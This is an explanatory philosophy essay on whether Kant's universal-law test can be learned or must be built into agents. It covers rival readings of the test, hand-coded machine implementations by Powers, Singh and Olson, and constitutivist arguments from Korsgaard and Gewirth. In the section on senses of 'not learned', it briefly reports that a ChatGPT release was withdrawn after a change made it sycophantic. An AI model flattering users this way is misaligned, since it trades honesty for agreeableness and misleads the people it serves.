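# Can universal-law moral reasoning be learned, or must it be built in?

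## The universal-law test, and what it would mean to learn it

The universal-law test is a method for judging whether a person may act on a given principle. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed it in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). You ask whether you could will that everyone act on the principle behind what you are about to do. If you could not, you may not act on it yourself. The everyday question "What if everybody did that?" roughly resembles the test. Philosophers have argued since Kant's lifetime about what, if anything, the test rules out.

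People disagree separately about where the ability to reason this way comes from. Kant thought that it belongs to reason itself and that ordinary people use it without instruction. Others trace moral principles to evolution, upbringing, or reciprocal dealings with other people. Engineers who build artificial agents face the same question in practice, because they can try either to write such a principle into a system or to set up conditions in which the system might acquire it. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as having the principle and what counts as learning it.

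### The formula and the lying promise

Kant calls the principle a person acts on a maxim. A maxim can reflect that person's ignorance and inclinations, unlike a law, which is a principle every rational being ought to act on. Written out, a maxim has the form "I will do this action, in these circumstances, for this purpose", and the purpose must be included. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Christine Korsgaard (1985) rejects another commentator's sample maxim, about killing any newborn under six pounds, because it leaves out the mother's reason for the killing, and Kant wants to test that reason.

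Kant's formula is to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. He adds a variant that is easier to picture, in which you act as if your maxim were about to become a law of nature. You imagine a world, called the world of the universal law, in which everyone with your purpose acts on your maxim as regularly as stones fall.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs a loan he knows he can never repay, and who knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it. Kant asks whether he may make the promise anyway. He first sets aside whether the lie would help the man or come back to hurt him, because neither answer would show that it is right. Instead, the man must imagine his maxim as a law. Everyone short of money would then promise whatever gets them a loan, and lenders, knowing this, would laugh at such promises. The man therefore wants to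 get money by promising while also wanting a world in which such promises get nobody any money.

Kant uses the imagined world to test the maxim, and the maxim fails there even if the real lie would harm no one. He is not predicting that this one lie will destroy trust. A single false promise probably leaves lending much as it was.

### Two ways to fail

The lying promise shows what commentators call a contradiction in conception, because its maxim cannot even be conceived as a universal law. Other maxims can be conceived as universal laws but not willed, which is a contradiction in the will. Kant's example is a comfortable man who sees others struggling and decides neither to take anything from them nor to help them. Kant grants that a world of such people could exist, and adds that it might go better than one in which everyone chatters about benevolence and cheats when he can. But the man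 cannot will such a world, because some day he will need help himself, and by his own will he would have removed any hope of getting it.

Kant ties the conception test to strict duties, which allow no exceptions for convenience, and the will test to wide duties, which leave some choice about how much to do.

The will test depends on some facts about the agent. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, reports Onora O'Neill's explanation of why refusing to help others fails the test. O'Neill, a leading modern interpreter of Kant, argues that agents who know that they are vulnerable and often need others to survive as agents cannot consistently will a world of egoists. She treats that need as an empirical fact about human beings. A creature that never needed anyone might consistently will such a world, and a creature that did need others would have to learn that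 it did before it could get the right answer from the test.

### What kind of contradiction?

Korsgaard sorts the readings of "contradiction" into a logical, a teleological and a practical one.

On the logical reading, the contradiction is that the action would be impossible in a world where everyone acted on the maxim. If everyone made false promises to repay money, the practice of promising repayment would end, so one would be imagining a world full of promises that nobody could make there. Much of Kant's wording favours this reading, as when he writes that such a maxim would destroy itself. Korsgaard objects that this test fails to rule out some killing. Promising is a convention and can cease to exist, but killing depends only on the laws of nature, so it remains possible however common it becomes. She imagines a parent whose maxim is to kill children who cry at night more than average,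 in order to get enough sleep. A world where all such parents did this would be horrible but conceivable. Dietrichson, whose example she is adapting, would leave such cases to the will test. Korsgaard answers that the duty not to kill a child would then be the wrong kind of duty, because it would allow the same latitude as duties of generosity or self-improvement.

The teleological reading treats the imagined world as a system in which each instinct or kind of action has a natural purpose. Kant's argument about suicide appeals to such a purpose. He argues that the feeling that moves a person to end a painful life exists to further life, so a nature in which it destroyed life would contradict itself. Korsgaard thinks this derivation fails. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, replies that she misunderstands the role of natural purposes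 for Kant, and that the logical reading is truer to the text than the one she prefers.

Korsgaard prefers the practical reading, under which a maxim fails when its action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. She admits that Kant's texts contain language for all three readings and that he may not have noticed the differences, so her defence is mainly philosophical. The practical reading handles cheating very well, because cheating works only while most people do not cheat. It is less clear how it handles the sleepless parent, because killing a noisy child seems to bring quiet however many parents do the same.

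Kleingeld summarises a broader objection from Hegel, who argued that a world without property contains no contradiction, so the test condemns theft only if one already assumes that there should be property. The practical reading partly answers this, because the imagined world frustrates the thief's own purpose and the test needs no outside value. Kleingeld's own answer starts from the words "at the same time", which most commentators leave out when they restate the formula. She locates the contradiction between two things that a person wills at once, that the maxim be his own and that it be a law for all. For example, the borrower wills that he get money by a false promise while also willing a world in which nobody can get money that way.

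Each reading of the test requires a learner to know different things, and anyone who formalizes the test for a machine has to choose a reading first. The practical reading requires knowing one's own purpose and predicting what would happen to it if everyone acted the same way. The logical reading requires understanding what a practice is and when it has ceased to exist, and the teleological reading requires a whole theory of what instincts are for. Kant claims that the test takes no worldly shrewdness, but this is hard to believe about the prediction step, because someone who had never met a lender would not know how lenders respond to worthless promises. He does allow elsewhere that people need judgement sharpened by experience to see where moral laws apply. So almost everyone can accept that the facts used in the test can be learned. It is harder to explain how an agent comes to apply the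 test at all, and to take the answer seriously.

### Three ideas that share the word "universal"

R. M. Hare, the philosopher who introduced the term "universalizability", used it to mean that one must judge like cases alike. If it is wrong for you to do something, it is wrong for me in the same situation, unless I can point to a difference that matters. Applying this rule doesn't require imagining a world in which everybody does the same thing at once. The rule also forbids very little by itself, and Hare derived a version of utilitarianism from it only by adding his own standard, the satisfaction of the preferences of everyone affected.

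Rule consequentialists judge a rule by what would happen if everybody acted on it. R. F. Harrod argued in 1936 that a single lie often does modest harm and sometimes does good, but that universal lying would make communication impossible. He thought this justified condemning even the harmless lie. John Stuart Mill thought that Kant was also judging rules by their consequences without admitting it, since Kant had shown only that nobody would choose those consequences. Korsgaard replies that Mill's account leaves the word "contradiction" with no meaning. One could rescue the word by defining a rational being as one that opposes bad consequences, but that would assume the link between reason and morality that Kant was trying to establish.

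Kant asks whether one can will a maxim as a universal law while also acting on it. Fare-dodging can be used to compare this idea with the other two. Take the maxim "I will ride the tram without a ticket, when no inspector is aboard, to get the journey for nothing". If everyone with that purpose did this, the company would put up gates or stop running trams, and nobody could get the journey for nothing. In this case all three ideas agree, because the maxim defeats itself, the results are bad, and most dodgers would object if others did it to them.

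A rider with a grudge might instead dodge fares to bankrupt the tram company. If everyone dodged fares, he would get what he wants, so there is no practical contradiction. He may also be consistent, happy for anyone with the same grudge to join in. A rule consequentialist would still forbid it if trams do more good than harm. Another rider takes the six o'clock tram because it is empty. If everyone who wanted an empty tram took that one, it would be full, so her maxim defeats itself although she harms no one. A defender of Kant will say that this misdescribes her intention, which is to travel at whatever hour is quiet, and everyone could do that. The test gives sensible answers only when an act is given the relevant description, neither too narrow nor too broad, and finding that description is itself a skill.

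### Four things an agent might learn

Suppose that Kant's idea is the one at issue. An agent could still learn any of these:

1. conduct that happens to fit universal rules;
2. particular rules that apply to everyone;
3. the test itself, as a procedure for new cases;
4. acceptance of the test as binding, even against the agent's own interest.

A tram passenger can have each of these without the next. She might buy a ticket every day because inspectors are common on her line and the fine is steep. Her conduct is just what a universal rule would require. Kant gives the similar example of a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as anyone else because his business depends on it. His customers get honest service, but they have no reason to believe that he acts on a principle of honesty. Kant calls such conformity "contingent and precarious"; the passenger, for example, would stop paying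 if there were no inspectors.

A second passenger pays whether or not anyone is checking. Her parents taught her that everybody must pay on the tram, and she applies this to strangers and to herself. Then she starts a job in an office where people are meant to leave a coin in a tin for each cup of coffee. Nobody taught her a rule about coffee, so she drinks it, leaves nothing and feels no unease. She could keep learning new rules, one for coffee and then one for shared bicycles, without ever seeing why these cases belong together.

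A third passenger does see it. She can state the free coffee drinker's maxim, imagine everyone acting on it, and conclude that it fails because the tin would be empty and the coffee gone. She can do the same for new cases, but she still takes the coffee. She understands the test as she might understand the rules of a card game that other people are playing, and she could get full marks in an ethics exam. Using the test doesn't require reciting the formula. Kant thinks that ordinary people use the principle as their standard without ever framing it in abstract terms. Good evidence that someone uses the procedure would therefore be a pattern of verdicts on unfamiliar cases.

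A fourth passenger would also have to treat the result as settling what she may do, even when it costs her money and nobody is looking. She could still break the rule sometimes. Kant observes that when we break a duty, we want the opposite of our maxim to remain the law, but make an exception for ourselves, perhaps "only for this once". Someone who accepts the test may therefore dodge a fare on a wet night and know that she is making an exception she could not defend.

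That makes acceptance hard to observe, because the third passenger, when in a generous mood, behaves just like the fourth. Kant doubts that any example can show a will moved by the law alone, because fear of disgrace or a vague worry about other dangers may also be influencing it unnoticed.

Claims about what agents can learn often concern the top of this list. For example, in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton cite research in which AI agents develop cooperative relations and solve some collective action problems without anyone having programmed in the social norms. This is evidence that agents can learn conduct that fits universal rules, and possibly the rules as well. But an agent can solve such a problem without taking a new maxim and asking whether it could will that maxim as law.

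### Four senses of "not learned"

"Innate" is the obvious opposite of "learned". Evolution puts an innate principle in place before the individual has any experience that could teach it. Chai and Railton point out that long selection has favoured pro-social capacities and emotions in humans, whereas AI agents have no such history. Kant would not have been satisfied with an innate moral sense. He writes that an "implanted sense" might be better than nothing, but it could yield only a rule for creatures who happen to be made as we are, and a moral law has to hold for every rational being.

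Kant claims that we know the principle a priori, meaning that its authority does not rest on experience. This concerns how the principle is justified and leaves open how a person comes to have it. He writes that a healthy understanding needs enlightening here more than teaching, and that one can make people aware of their own principle, as Socrates did, without telling them anything new. An agent might need years among other people before it first used a principle that it knows a priori. Similarly, children need counting lessons before they can see that seven and five must make twelve, even though nobody proves the sum by observation.

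A programmer can also write the test in. A robot might, for example, run each of its plans through a checking routine before it boards the tram. The robot then has the procedure, at least for the maxims the routine can handle, but it has found nothing out for itself. It is odd to ask whether the robot accepts the test as binding, because it cannot skip the check.

The remaining sense causes the most confusion. A designer may reward outputs that agree with a rule, or choose training texts that teach it, without writing the rule into the system. Engineers call this learning, with some justification, since training does change the system, but the designer picked the standard beforehand. Chai and Railton stress that what AI agents learn from interacting with others depends heavily on their reward functions. They also give an example of such choices going wrong, in which OpenAI withdrew a release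 of ChatGPT after a change apparently meant to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic. So a designer's choices can produce a principle that the designer didn't want.

Parents choose rewards and stories for their children too, and few people would conclude that children learn nothing about morals. A workable way to distinguish learned from built-in reasoning is to look at what the learner was given. If it was rewarded for verdicts that already matched the universal-law test, the standard came from whoever set the reward. If the agent sought only quick, cheap journeys and still came to test its maxims, it learned to do so by acting among others. Most real cases probably fall between these two, and the case of children surely does.

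### Which agents, and which question

Chai and Railton describe agency by seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the surroundings, having goals, expecting more value from some actions than others, choosing among actions, planning, learning when expectations fail, and doing all this without outside control. They count a robot vacuum cleaner, which can learn the layout of a room, as a modest sort of agent because it has enough of these capacities. It has no maxim, though, because it doesn't represent the principle on which it acts. Kant requires much more, since for him a will is the capacity to act on one's representation of laws, and only rational beings have it. The agents that matter here, which might include machines, pursue goals among other agents, learn from what happens, and can represent their own reasons for acting well enough to examine them.

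Could such an agent start without the test in any of the four senses and learn it by acting among others in a shared world? Kant would object to the starting point, because he held that a rational agent never lacks the principle and that experience could at most bring it into use. For everyone else, the answer will depend on which of the four the agent is to learn. Hardly anyone doubts that experience can teach an agent to pay its fare, or even to believe that everybody should. People disagree about whether experience can teach the procedure and whether it can teach an agent to accept the procedure as binding, and these two questions may have different answers.

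## Writing the test into a machine by hand

Someone who codes the universal-law test by hand has to spell out everything a person takes for granted when asking "What if everybody did that?" A machine that learned the test would have to get those same assumptions from somewhere else. The few, small attempts so far show fairly exactly what the test needs before it can produce a verdict.

### A consistency check needs facts

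Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three ways a machine might apply the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle. In the first, which he calls mere consistency, the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts it has. In the second, commonsense practical reasoning, it also draws conclusions that hold only until something overrides them. In the third, coherency, deliberating resembles revising a set of beliefs when a new one doesn't fit. In the 2011 reprint, Powers asks only for "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation" and remarks that a great many humans may do no better.

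Even that is hard to get. An earlier paper of his, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, warns that the consistency test may be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The lying promise, "I will promise falsely to get a loan," is not such a maxim. Its contradiction appears only when someone adds facts about how lenders behave.

Adding such facts raises Powers's other worry, that the reasoning may be non-monotonic. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion already drawn, but in reasoning about promises it can. If you expect your neighbour to repay you and then hear that he cheated his brother, you stop expecting it. A program for reasoning about a world of universal lying has to cancel many such expectations while keeping its other facts about people and money.

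### Singh's program

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented Korsgaard's practical reading as a program in Isabelle, software that searches for proofs and checks them. The program adds about 100 lines to an existing logic of obligation. Singh writes a maxim as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. An agent wills the maxim if she does the act whenever the circumstances hold. The maxim is effective if the goal comes about when she wills the maxim and not otherwise. The program classifies a maxim as forbidden if it stops being effective once everyone wills it.

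To have the program classify lying as wrong, Singh supplied a definition and a social fact. Under the definition, a liar's goal requires someone to believe the falsehood. The social fact is that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. Given the same fact, the program permits joking, because a joke doesn't need anyone to believe it.

Singh also tested a standard objection to Kant, in which a murderer at your door asks where his intended victim is. Critics say that if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers, so even this lie fails the test. Korsgaard replies that the murderer conceals his purpose and thinks you don't know who he is, so he will believe you, and the maxim is really one of lying to a liar. The program returns "permissible", which is Korsgaard's answer, but it doesn't use her reasoning. According to a comment in the code, the common-sense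 assumptions are too weak to yield a prohibition, and the proof never uses them.

While coding the formula, Singh found a problem that commentators had not discussed. The formula becomes inconsistent if it covers maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", so Singh had to exclude them. Singh's version passes all eight tests that Singh drew up from moral intuition and the philosophical literature, while Moshe Kroy's 1976 attempt passes two and the bare logic passes none. But Singh checked the code against these tests while writing it, so the score mainly shows that the program does what its author intended.

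### Karli's promise to Jan

In Singh's program, the step from "this would no longer work" to "this is forbidden" is an axiom. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) tries to show why a maxim that would stop working creates a contradiction in the agent's own will. He calls his system the Formula of the Universal Law Logic and demonstrates it with written proofs. His main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and is thinking of getting it from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay it.

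Olson writes a maxim as a pair, an action and the purpose for which the agent does it:

$$\mathit{For}(\mathit{Does}(\mathit{karli}, \mathit{falsePromise}(\mathit{jan})),\ \mathit{HasTravelMoney}(\mathit{karli}))$$

This reads "Karli makes a false promise to Jan in order to have travel money". Two operators give the pair its meaning. *Wills* connects an agent with a state of affairs she is committed to bringing about. An agent who wills something does not will its opposite, also wills whatever follows from it, and must be alive to will anything. *Causes* connects an action with a result that holds whenever the agent does the action. A further rule links the two operators by requiring anyone who acts on a maxim to regard the action as a cause of the purpose. Karli lies to Jan because she thinks lying will get her the travel money.

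Karli's maxim mentions two particular people, and a law for everyone can't do that. Olson therefore replaces the names with variables. The agent, and anything named in the purpose, becomes "every". Anything named only in the action becomes "some". Jan appears only in the action, so the law that comes out is

$$\forall a_1.\ \mathit{Wills}(a_1, \mathit{HasTravelMoney}(a_1)) \rightarrow \exists a_2.\ \mathit{Does}(a_1, \mathit{falsePromise}(a_2))$$

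In English, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone, who need not be Jan.

The check supposes that Karli wills this law and, in the same world, wills to act on her own maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. The proof runs as follows:

1. Somebody besides Karli wants travel money. (Olson supplies this as a background fact.) Under the law, that person makes a false promise.
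2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. (Olson supplies this too.) So in this world nobody believes such promises.
3. A promise gets the promiser money only if the other person believes it. (This is the last fact he supplies.) So promising gets nobody any money, and Karli's promise to Jan gets her none.
4. Karli wills whatever follows from the law she wills, so she wills that her promise not be a means to travel money. In willing her maxim, she also wills that it be one.

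She cannot will both, so she may not make the promise. Kleingeld found the contradiction in the same place.

Olson's background fact in step 2 is far too strong, however. It makes one false promise anywhere enough to end all belief in promises, which removes the difference between Kant's imagined world and the real one. Karli's own lie is a false promise, so it would already stop Jan from believing her, and the contradiction would follow from her maxim alone, without the universal law. If any stranger has ever lied about repaying a loan, an honest request for travel money also fails the test, because nobody believes promises any more.

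Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, which "all" and "some" cannot express, and he plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". A better proof would then need a rough estimate of how much false promising lenders tolerate before they stop lending, which nobody could work out from the concept of a promise.

### Murder, surgery and refusing to help

In Olson's next case, Karli murders Jan, the other candidate for a job, in order to be hired over her and to possess the job securely. Olson supplies the facts that murdering a rival achieves this purpose only if nobody murders you, and that somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. Since Jan now appears in the purpose, the law covers every rival, and everyone who wants to be hired over someone kills that person. Somebody therefore kills Karli, so murdering Jan no longer secures her the job.

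This argument depends heavily on the word "securely". Singh, following Korsgaard, deals similarly with the parent who kills a crying child. A mother who wants to sleep must also want to be alive, and in a world where parents kill noisy children she might not have survived her own infancy. Both arguments add the agent's safety to her purpose, so they don't apply to a murderer who doesn't care about his safety. They also give an odd account of why murder is wrong, which surely has more to do with the victim than with the murderer's own security.

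Olson contrasts the murder with surgery. Suppose Karli is a surgeon who cuts into Jan, a willing patient, to save her life. The physical act may be much like a stabbing, but surgery still saves lives when every surgeon does it, so no contradiction follows. Testing an action together with its purpose has a real advantage here, because Olson's machine doesn't need the exception for surgeons that a simple "do not harm" rule would require.

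For the maxim of never helping anyone in order to have leisure, Olson supplies the facts that everyone wants leisure and that every agent needs someone else's help to stay alive. If nobody helps anybody, Karli is not alive. She must be alive to will anything, so she wills both that she is alive and that she is not. Olson classes this as a contradiction in the will because it involves what any act of willing requires, rather than Karli's particular purpose. He writes the need for help into the machine, whereas O'Neill treated it as an empirical truth about human beings. The duty he derives keeps the maxim's purpose, so read literally, it oddly requires Karli to help someone in order to have leisure.

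Olson claims that his logic reaches moral verdicts without any built-in moral intuition, given enough ordinary facts. None of the seven facts he supplies is moral, but he chose each of them knowing which verdict he wanted, and the verdicts depend on them completely. His rule permits any maxim from which no contradiction follows. Without the fact about when people believe promises, Karli may lie to Jan. A machine with no facts about the world would permit nearly everything, and it would become stricter as it learned. Anyone teaching a machine this way should probably not let it act on its early verdicts.

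### Which description goes into the test?

Singh's program and Olson's logic both start from a maxim that someone has already written. Elizabeth Anscombe complained in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) that Kant's test is useless until we know which description of an act is relevant, and neither system solves this problem.

A dishonest person can exploit this by tailoring the maxim until it passes. Singh's example is a man who reasons, "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If every John Doe did this, lenders would hardly notice, so the maxim still works when universalised. Olson's substitution would catch the crudest cases, because it turns every proper name into a variable. But it doesn't replace descriptions, so a borrower could use his rare blood group or exact height instead.

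Descriptions can also be too broad. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is true of her murdering Jan. People also destroy collections of cells every time they cook dinner, so the machine might, as Olson notes, permit the murder under that description.

A poor description can also make an innocent act fail, as with the traveller who likes the empty six o'clock tram. Singh mentions a more serious case, in which a man's maxim is to marry a man because he wants to spend his life with him. Critics of Kant worry that this maxim fails, since human reproduction would end if everyone adopted it. (On the practical reading this is not obvious, because the man's purpose is to share a life with his husband.) Kantians often reply that the maxim should begin "When I love a man", and then everyone can act on it. The reply sounds right, but it depends on knowing that people generally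 marry for love.

O'Neill's answer is that the maxim has to be the agent's real principle, so he can't pick whichever true description suits him. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes the same first step in recent Kantian versions of the test, where you identify a maxim that captures how you understand the action and your reasons for it. John Doe would tell the same lie if his name were Richard Roe, so his name is not part of his principle and he must leave it out. This requirement works well against people who tailor their maxims to pass the test, at least if they are honest with themselves. It works less well for people who sincerely misjudge their situation. A slave owner might honestly think of himself as managing his property, and his maxim would then never mention that the property is a person. The requirement helps even less with a program, because there may be no fact about which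 principle the program acts on beyond the one somebody typed in.

Barbara Herman argues in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) that people need some moral knowledge before they can use the test. She calls this knowledge the rules of moral salience. The rules pick out the features of a situation that call for moral attention, such as that an act would deceive or injure someone. Under these rules, the deceit must appear in the maxim, but the colour of the lender's hat need not. The test, rather than the rules, then determines whether the act is wrong. People acquire these rules as part of their upbringing.

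Herman's account seems closer to how people actually judge, but it implies that the test cannot be the source of all a child's moral knowledge, since she must learn what matters morally before she can test a maxim. If she grows up among people whose rules of salience are bad, she may in good faith apply the test to bad descriptions. Herman does allow people to criticise the rules they grew up with, by asking whether those rules treat others as rational agents. The slave owner could correct his rules this way if he were willing to ask.

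Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim to prevent tailoring. He accepts that context matters in moral reasoning and wants to find a safe way to put it back. In the meantime, the names of the actions still carry context, so whoever chooses the names can tailor the maxim just as easily. Calling a promise false includes the circumstance that the speaker does not intend to keep it, and describing the surgeon's action as cutting a *willing* patient includes the patient's consent.

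### What the code leaves open

Singh imagines a complete "ethics engine" with three parts, of which only the second exists. The first turns a real situation into a maxim, the second tests the maxim, and the third turns the verdict into a prescription for action. Singh's example is a drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. The first part would have to identify the hospital as relevant and include it in the maxim before the second could test it.

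A learner could plausibly supply the causal and social knowledge. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) build their own system around this division. They write a principle of universalisation in formal logic, derive from it a proposition about each planned action, and use observation to determine whether the proposition is true. For example, an agent that lends and borrows can find out how lenders treat people who default. But nobody has ever observed a world in which the agent's plan is a universal law. The agent sees communities with a few liars, or perhaps many, and must work out what would happen if everyone lied. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, think that building such a world in theory would take a great deal of computation. Some learning algorithms try to avoid this practical obstacle by directly estimating the value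 of an action when everyone takes it.

Learning could also help with descriptions, though here it is harder to say what the learner has found out for itself. Singh suggests using machine learning to formulate maxims. If people label the examples, the program learns which features those people think matter, so the standard comes from them. Herman would say that children start this way too. But a child may later ask whether the people who taught her were right, and a program trained only on the labels has no evident way to do that.

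Olson writes the formula itself into the machine, partly because he thinks a machine cannot learn what ought to be done just by observing what people do. He also writes in a rule that agents never will both a thing and its opposite. People often do this, as when they make exceptions for themselves, but Olson's logic can describe them only as a contradiction.

Neither system contains a reason to obey the verdict. When Olson's logic proves that a maxim is impermissible, the result is a theorem, and a machine could prove it and then make the false promise anyway. A programmer can prevent that by blocking every action that fails the test. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White reports Ryan Tonkens's objection that a machine built like this would merely follow rules someone else had fixed in advance, which is the opposite of what Kant meant by autonomy. In *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral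 agent?*, Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) object similarly that a Kantian agent turns her own maxims into laws and chooses those laws over her inclinations. Olson's Karli wants to travel, but the logic gives her no way to act on that inclination against the verdict.

Experience seems unlikely to fill this gap. It can teach an agent that people who break promises lose their friends, but that is a reason to keep promises only while somebody might find out. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) instead treat every action as based on reasons and derive ethical principles from what makes those reasons coherent. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) conclude that ethics constrains an autonomous agent from the inside. If they are right, nobody needs to teach or program a reason to obey ethical principles, because any machine that really acted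 for reasons would already have one.

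## Whether acting among others commits an agent to universal principles

Hooker and Kim's conclusion is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what acting is. Constitutivists often explain the idea with chess. Walden (2011), in *One and the Same Reason*, imagines a child who keeps asking why he should make a certain move. He can sensibly ask why he should castle, but if he asks why he should try to checkmate his opponent at all, the only answer is that this is the aim of chess. He can stop playing chess, but constitutivists think nobody can stop acting in the same way, so the norms of acting hold even for people who would rather they didn't.

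The difficulty for constitutivists is to get from acting for reasons to anything as demanding as the universal-law test.

### Korsgaard's law of one's own

In her later work, Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers the lawyer finds a newer will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress the newer will. The idea disgusts her, but she has read the philosopher David Hume and thinks unjust acts disgust her because they generally weaken the system of justice. This one wouldn't, because nobody would discover it. She comes to see her disgust as a habit that doesn't fit this case, and she would get rid of it if she could. An agent that had merely learned to dislike cheating could come to see its dislike the same way once it worked out how it had acquired it.

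Korsgaard thinks the lawyer has stopped reflecting too soon. The lawyer now wants to do whatever is useful, but she can also ask whether that inclination gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard builds her argument on our ability to keep asking this about each of our inclinations.

A dog that wants a sausage goes for it, but a person can ask whether wanting something is a reason to act. Once she asks, she can't act until she has an answer, and to answer she needs a principle for choosing which desires to act on. She could question a principle someone else gave her just as she questioned the desire, so she has to give herself one. The only requirement settled in advance is that it serve as a law for her. Korsgaard points out that the categorical imperative has the same requirement, that she choose a maxim she can regard as a law. A one-off decision would not be enough, because treating her purpose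 as a reason means treating it as one in every relevantly similar case.

Korsgaard herself says that this argument falls short of morality, though it looks like a quick proof of Kant's test, because laws can differ in scope. A person could adopt the law of acting on whatever she wants at the moment, or a law that looks after her interests over her whole life, which would make her an egoist. She reaches what Korsgaard calls the moral law only if her law covers every rational being. The moral law permits a maxim only if every rational being could accept it as part of a workable scheme of cooperation.

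According to Korsgaard, which law you follow depends on your practical identity, a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living. A woman may think of herself as a mother, a Catholic and a psychiatrist, and each identity gives her reasons. Being a psychiatrist, for example, gives her a reason not to repeat what her patients tell her. She could stop being a psychiatrist, but she needs some identity, because without one she would have no reasons to act. She has this need because she is human, so Korsgaard argues that if she takes any of her identities seriously, she must also value her own humanity.

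That last inference is open to doubt. A mother can value her children without valuing the part of her nature that makes her value things. Even if Korsgaard is right about this, it is unclear why the mother should value anyone else's humanity.

### Are reasons private?

Korsgaard thinks consistency requires me to admit that your humanity matters to you just as mine matters to me, but that consistency alone can't make your humanity matter to me. She therefore tries to show that reasons were never private.

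Korsgaard borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to share. Suppose you use "S" for a sensation you can't describe in any other way. You say "S" whenever you feel like it, so you can never say it wrongly, and a word you can't misuse has no meaning. On her reading, meaning takes two parties, one who lays down how to use a word and one who might fail to comply. She thinks reasons work the same way. You can play both parts yourself, by deciding to do something and then having to do it. But if you can bind yourself with a reason, she argues, you must be able to bind other people likewise.

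In her main example, a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The man realises that he would resent it and would think his tormentor had an obligation to stop, simply because he is someone. The stranger is someone too, so the man has the same obligation to her. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to hear her words as mere noise, which nobody who knows the language can do.

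Korsgaard herself raises the egoist's reply that this shows only how easily people give in to one another's pressure. The egoist has a good point. A torturer usually understands his victim's words well, and may be listening closely. He can see that she has a reason to want him to stop without having any such reason himself. The comparison with language shows at most that people can explain their reasons to each other and, if they care to, act on each other's. Joshua Gert goes further in *Wittgenstein, Korsgaard and the Publicity of Reasons* (2015) and argues that Wittgenstein's view of meaning harms Korsgaard's project. He notes that she now emphasises that she meant her argument only to be analogous to Wittgenstein's.

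In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, Beyleveld thinks that Korsgaard applies Wittgenstein to the wrong problem. Wittgenstein may help someone who accepts that he owes something to every agent but wonders whether the creature in front of him is an agent or only behaves like one. But that doubt arises when people apply a moral law, and Korsgaard still has to show that there is one.

### The egoist who makes no exceptions

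An egoist need not make an exception of himself. Suppose that Albert and Brenda both want to rent the same flat, and that Albert holds that everyone should pursue their own ends. He thinks Brenda ought to try to get the flat, and he would think her foolish if she didn't. He also hopes she fails, and he rings the landlord early to get the flat before she does. Similarly, a runner can think that the others in the race ought to try to win, while hoping that they lose.

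Albert's principle applies to everyone, and he judges similar cases the same way. That is all Hare's notion of universalizability requires, even though Brenda's interests play no part in Albert's decisions.

Kant's own test is harder for Albert to pass, because he has to will a world in which everyone acts as he does. When he needs a loan or help moving a piano, he cannot will such a world. But this is true only if he needs something from other people. If he doesn't, he can say that each agent has reasons to look after itself and none to look after others.

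### From "I need this" to "you must not take it"

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to argue Albert out of this position using only things that Albert already accepts. His book is *Reason and Morality* (1978). Beyleveld, who has defended the argument for decades with Gewirth's endorsement, sets it out from Albert's own point of view, roughly as follows:

1. Albert acts for a purpose, so he values that purpose enough to do something about it.
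2. If he needs something to achieve the purpose, he ought to get it or give the purpose up. If he denied this, he would not understand what it is to do one thing for the sake of another.
3. He needs some things whatever his purposes are. These include life, health, food, shelter, freedom of action, accurate information and enough mental balance to turn a wish into behaviour. So he ought to defend his having them, unless he is willing to damage his own ability to act.
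4. Brenda could take these things away. So Albert must hold that she ought not to, which means that he claims a right to them.
5. He must claim the right because he is an agent. If he claimed it because he was well born, he would be saying that he would have no right otherwise. But any agent has to claim it, well born or not.
6. If being an agent is enough to give Albert the right, it is enough to give it to Brenda and to every other agent.

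Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect every agent's right to what agents need in order to act.

The word "ought" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it expresses sensible advice for Albert, because he wants to be able to go on acting, while in step 4 it expresses a demand on Brenda. The English philosopher Bernard Williams accepted step 6 but thought that arguments of this kind fail when the agent first claims a right. Albert's need for food gives him a reason to stop Brenda from taking it, but it gives her no reason to leave it alone unless she cares about him. Albert could also refuse to agree that she may take it and still make no claim about rights. He wants freedom only because he wants particular things, such as the flat. If wanting something that much entitled him to claim a right to it, he should claim a right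 to the flat as well.

Beyleveld agrees that this refutes the argument Williams constructed, but denies that the argument was Gewirth's. On his account, Albert is bound to defend what he needs because he would misunderstand what an agent is if he thought otherwise. His claim to a right doesn't rest on his wanting something. Beyleveld also offers a shorter argument that leaves out step 4. Because he is an agent, Albert must accept both that he ought to defend what he needs and that Brenda ought to defend what she needs. Beyleveld concludes that Albert must think Brenda's principle holds because Albert is an agent, and must therefore act in accord with it himself.

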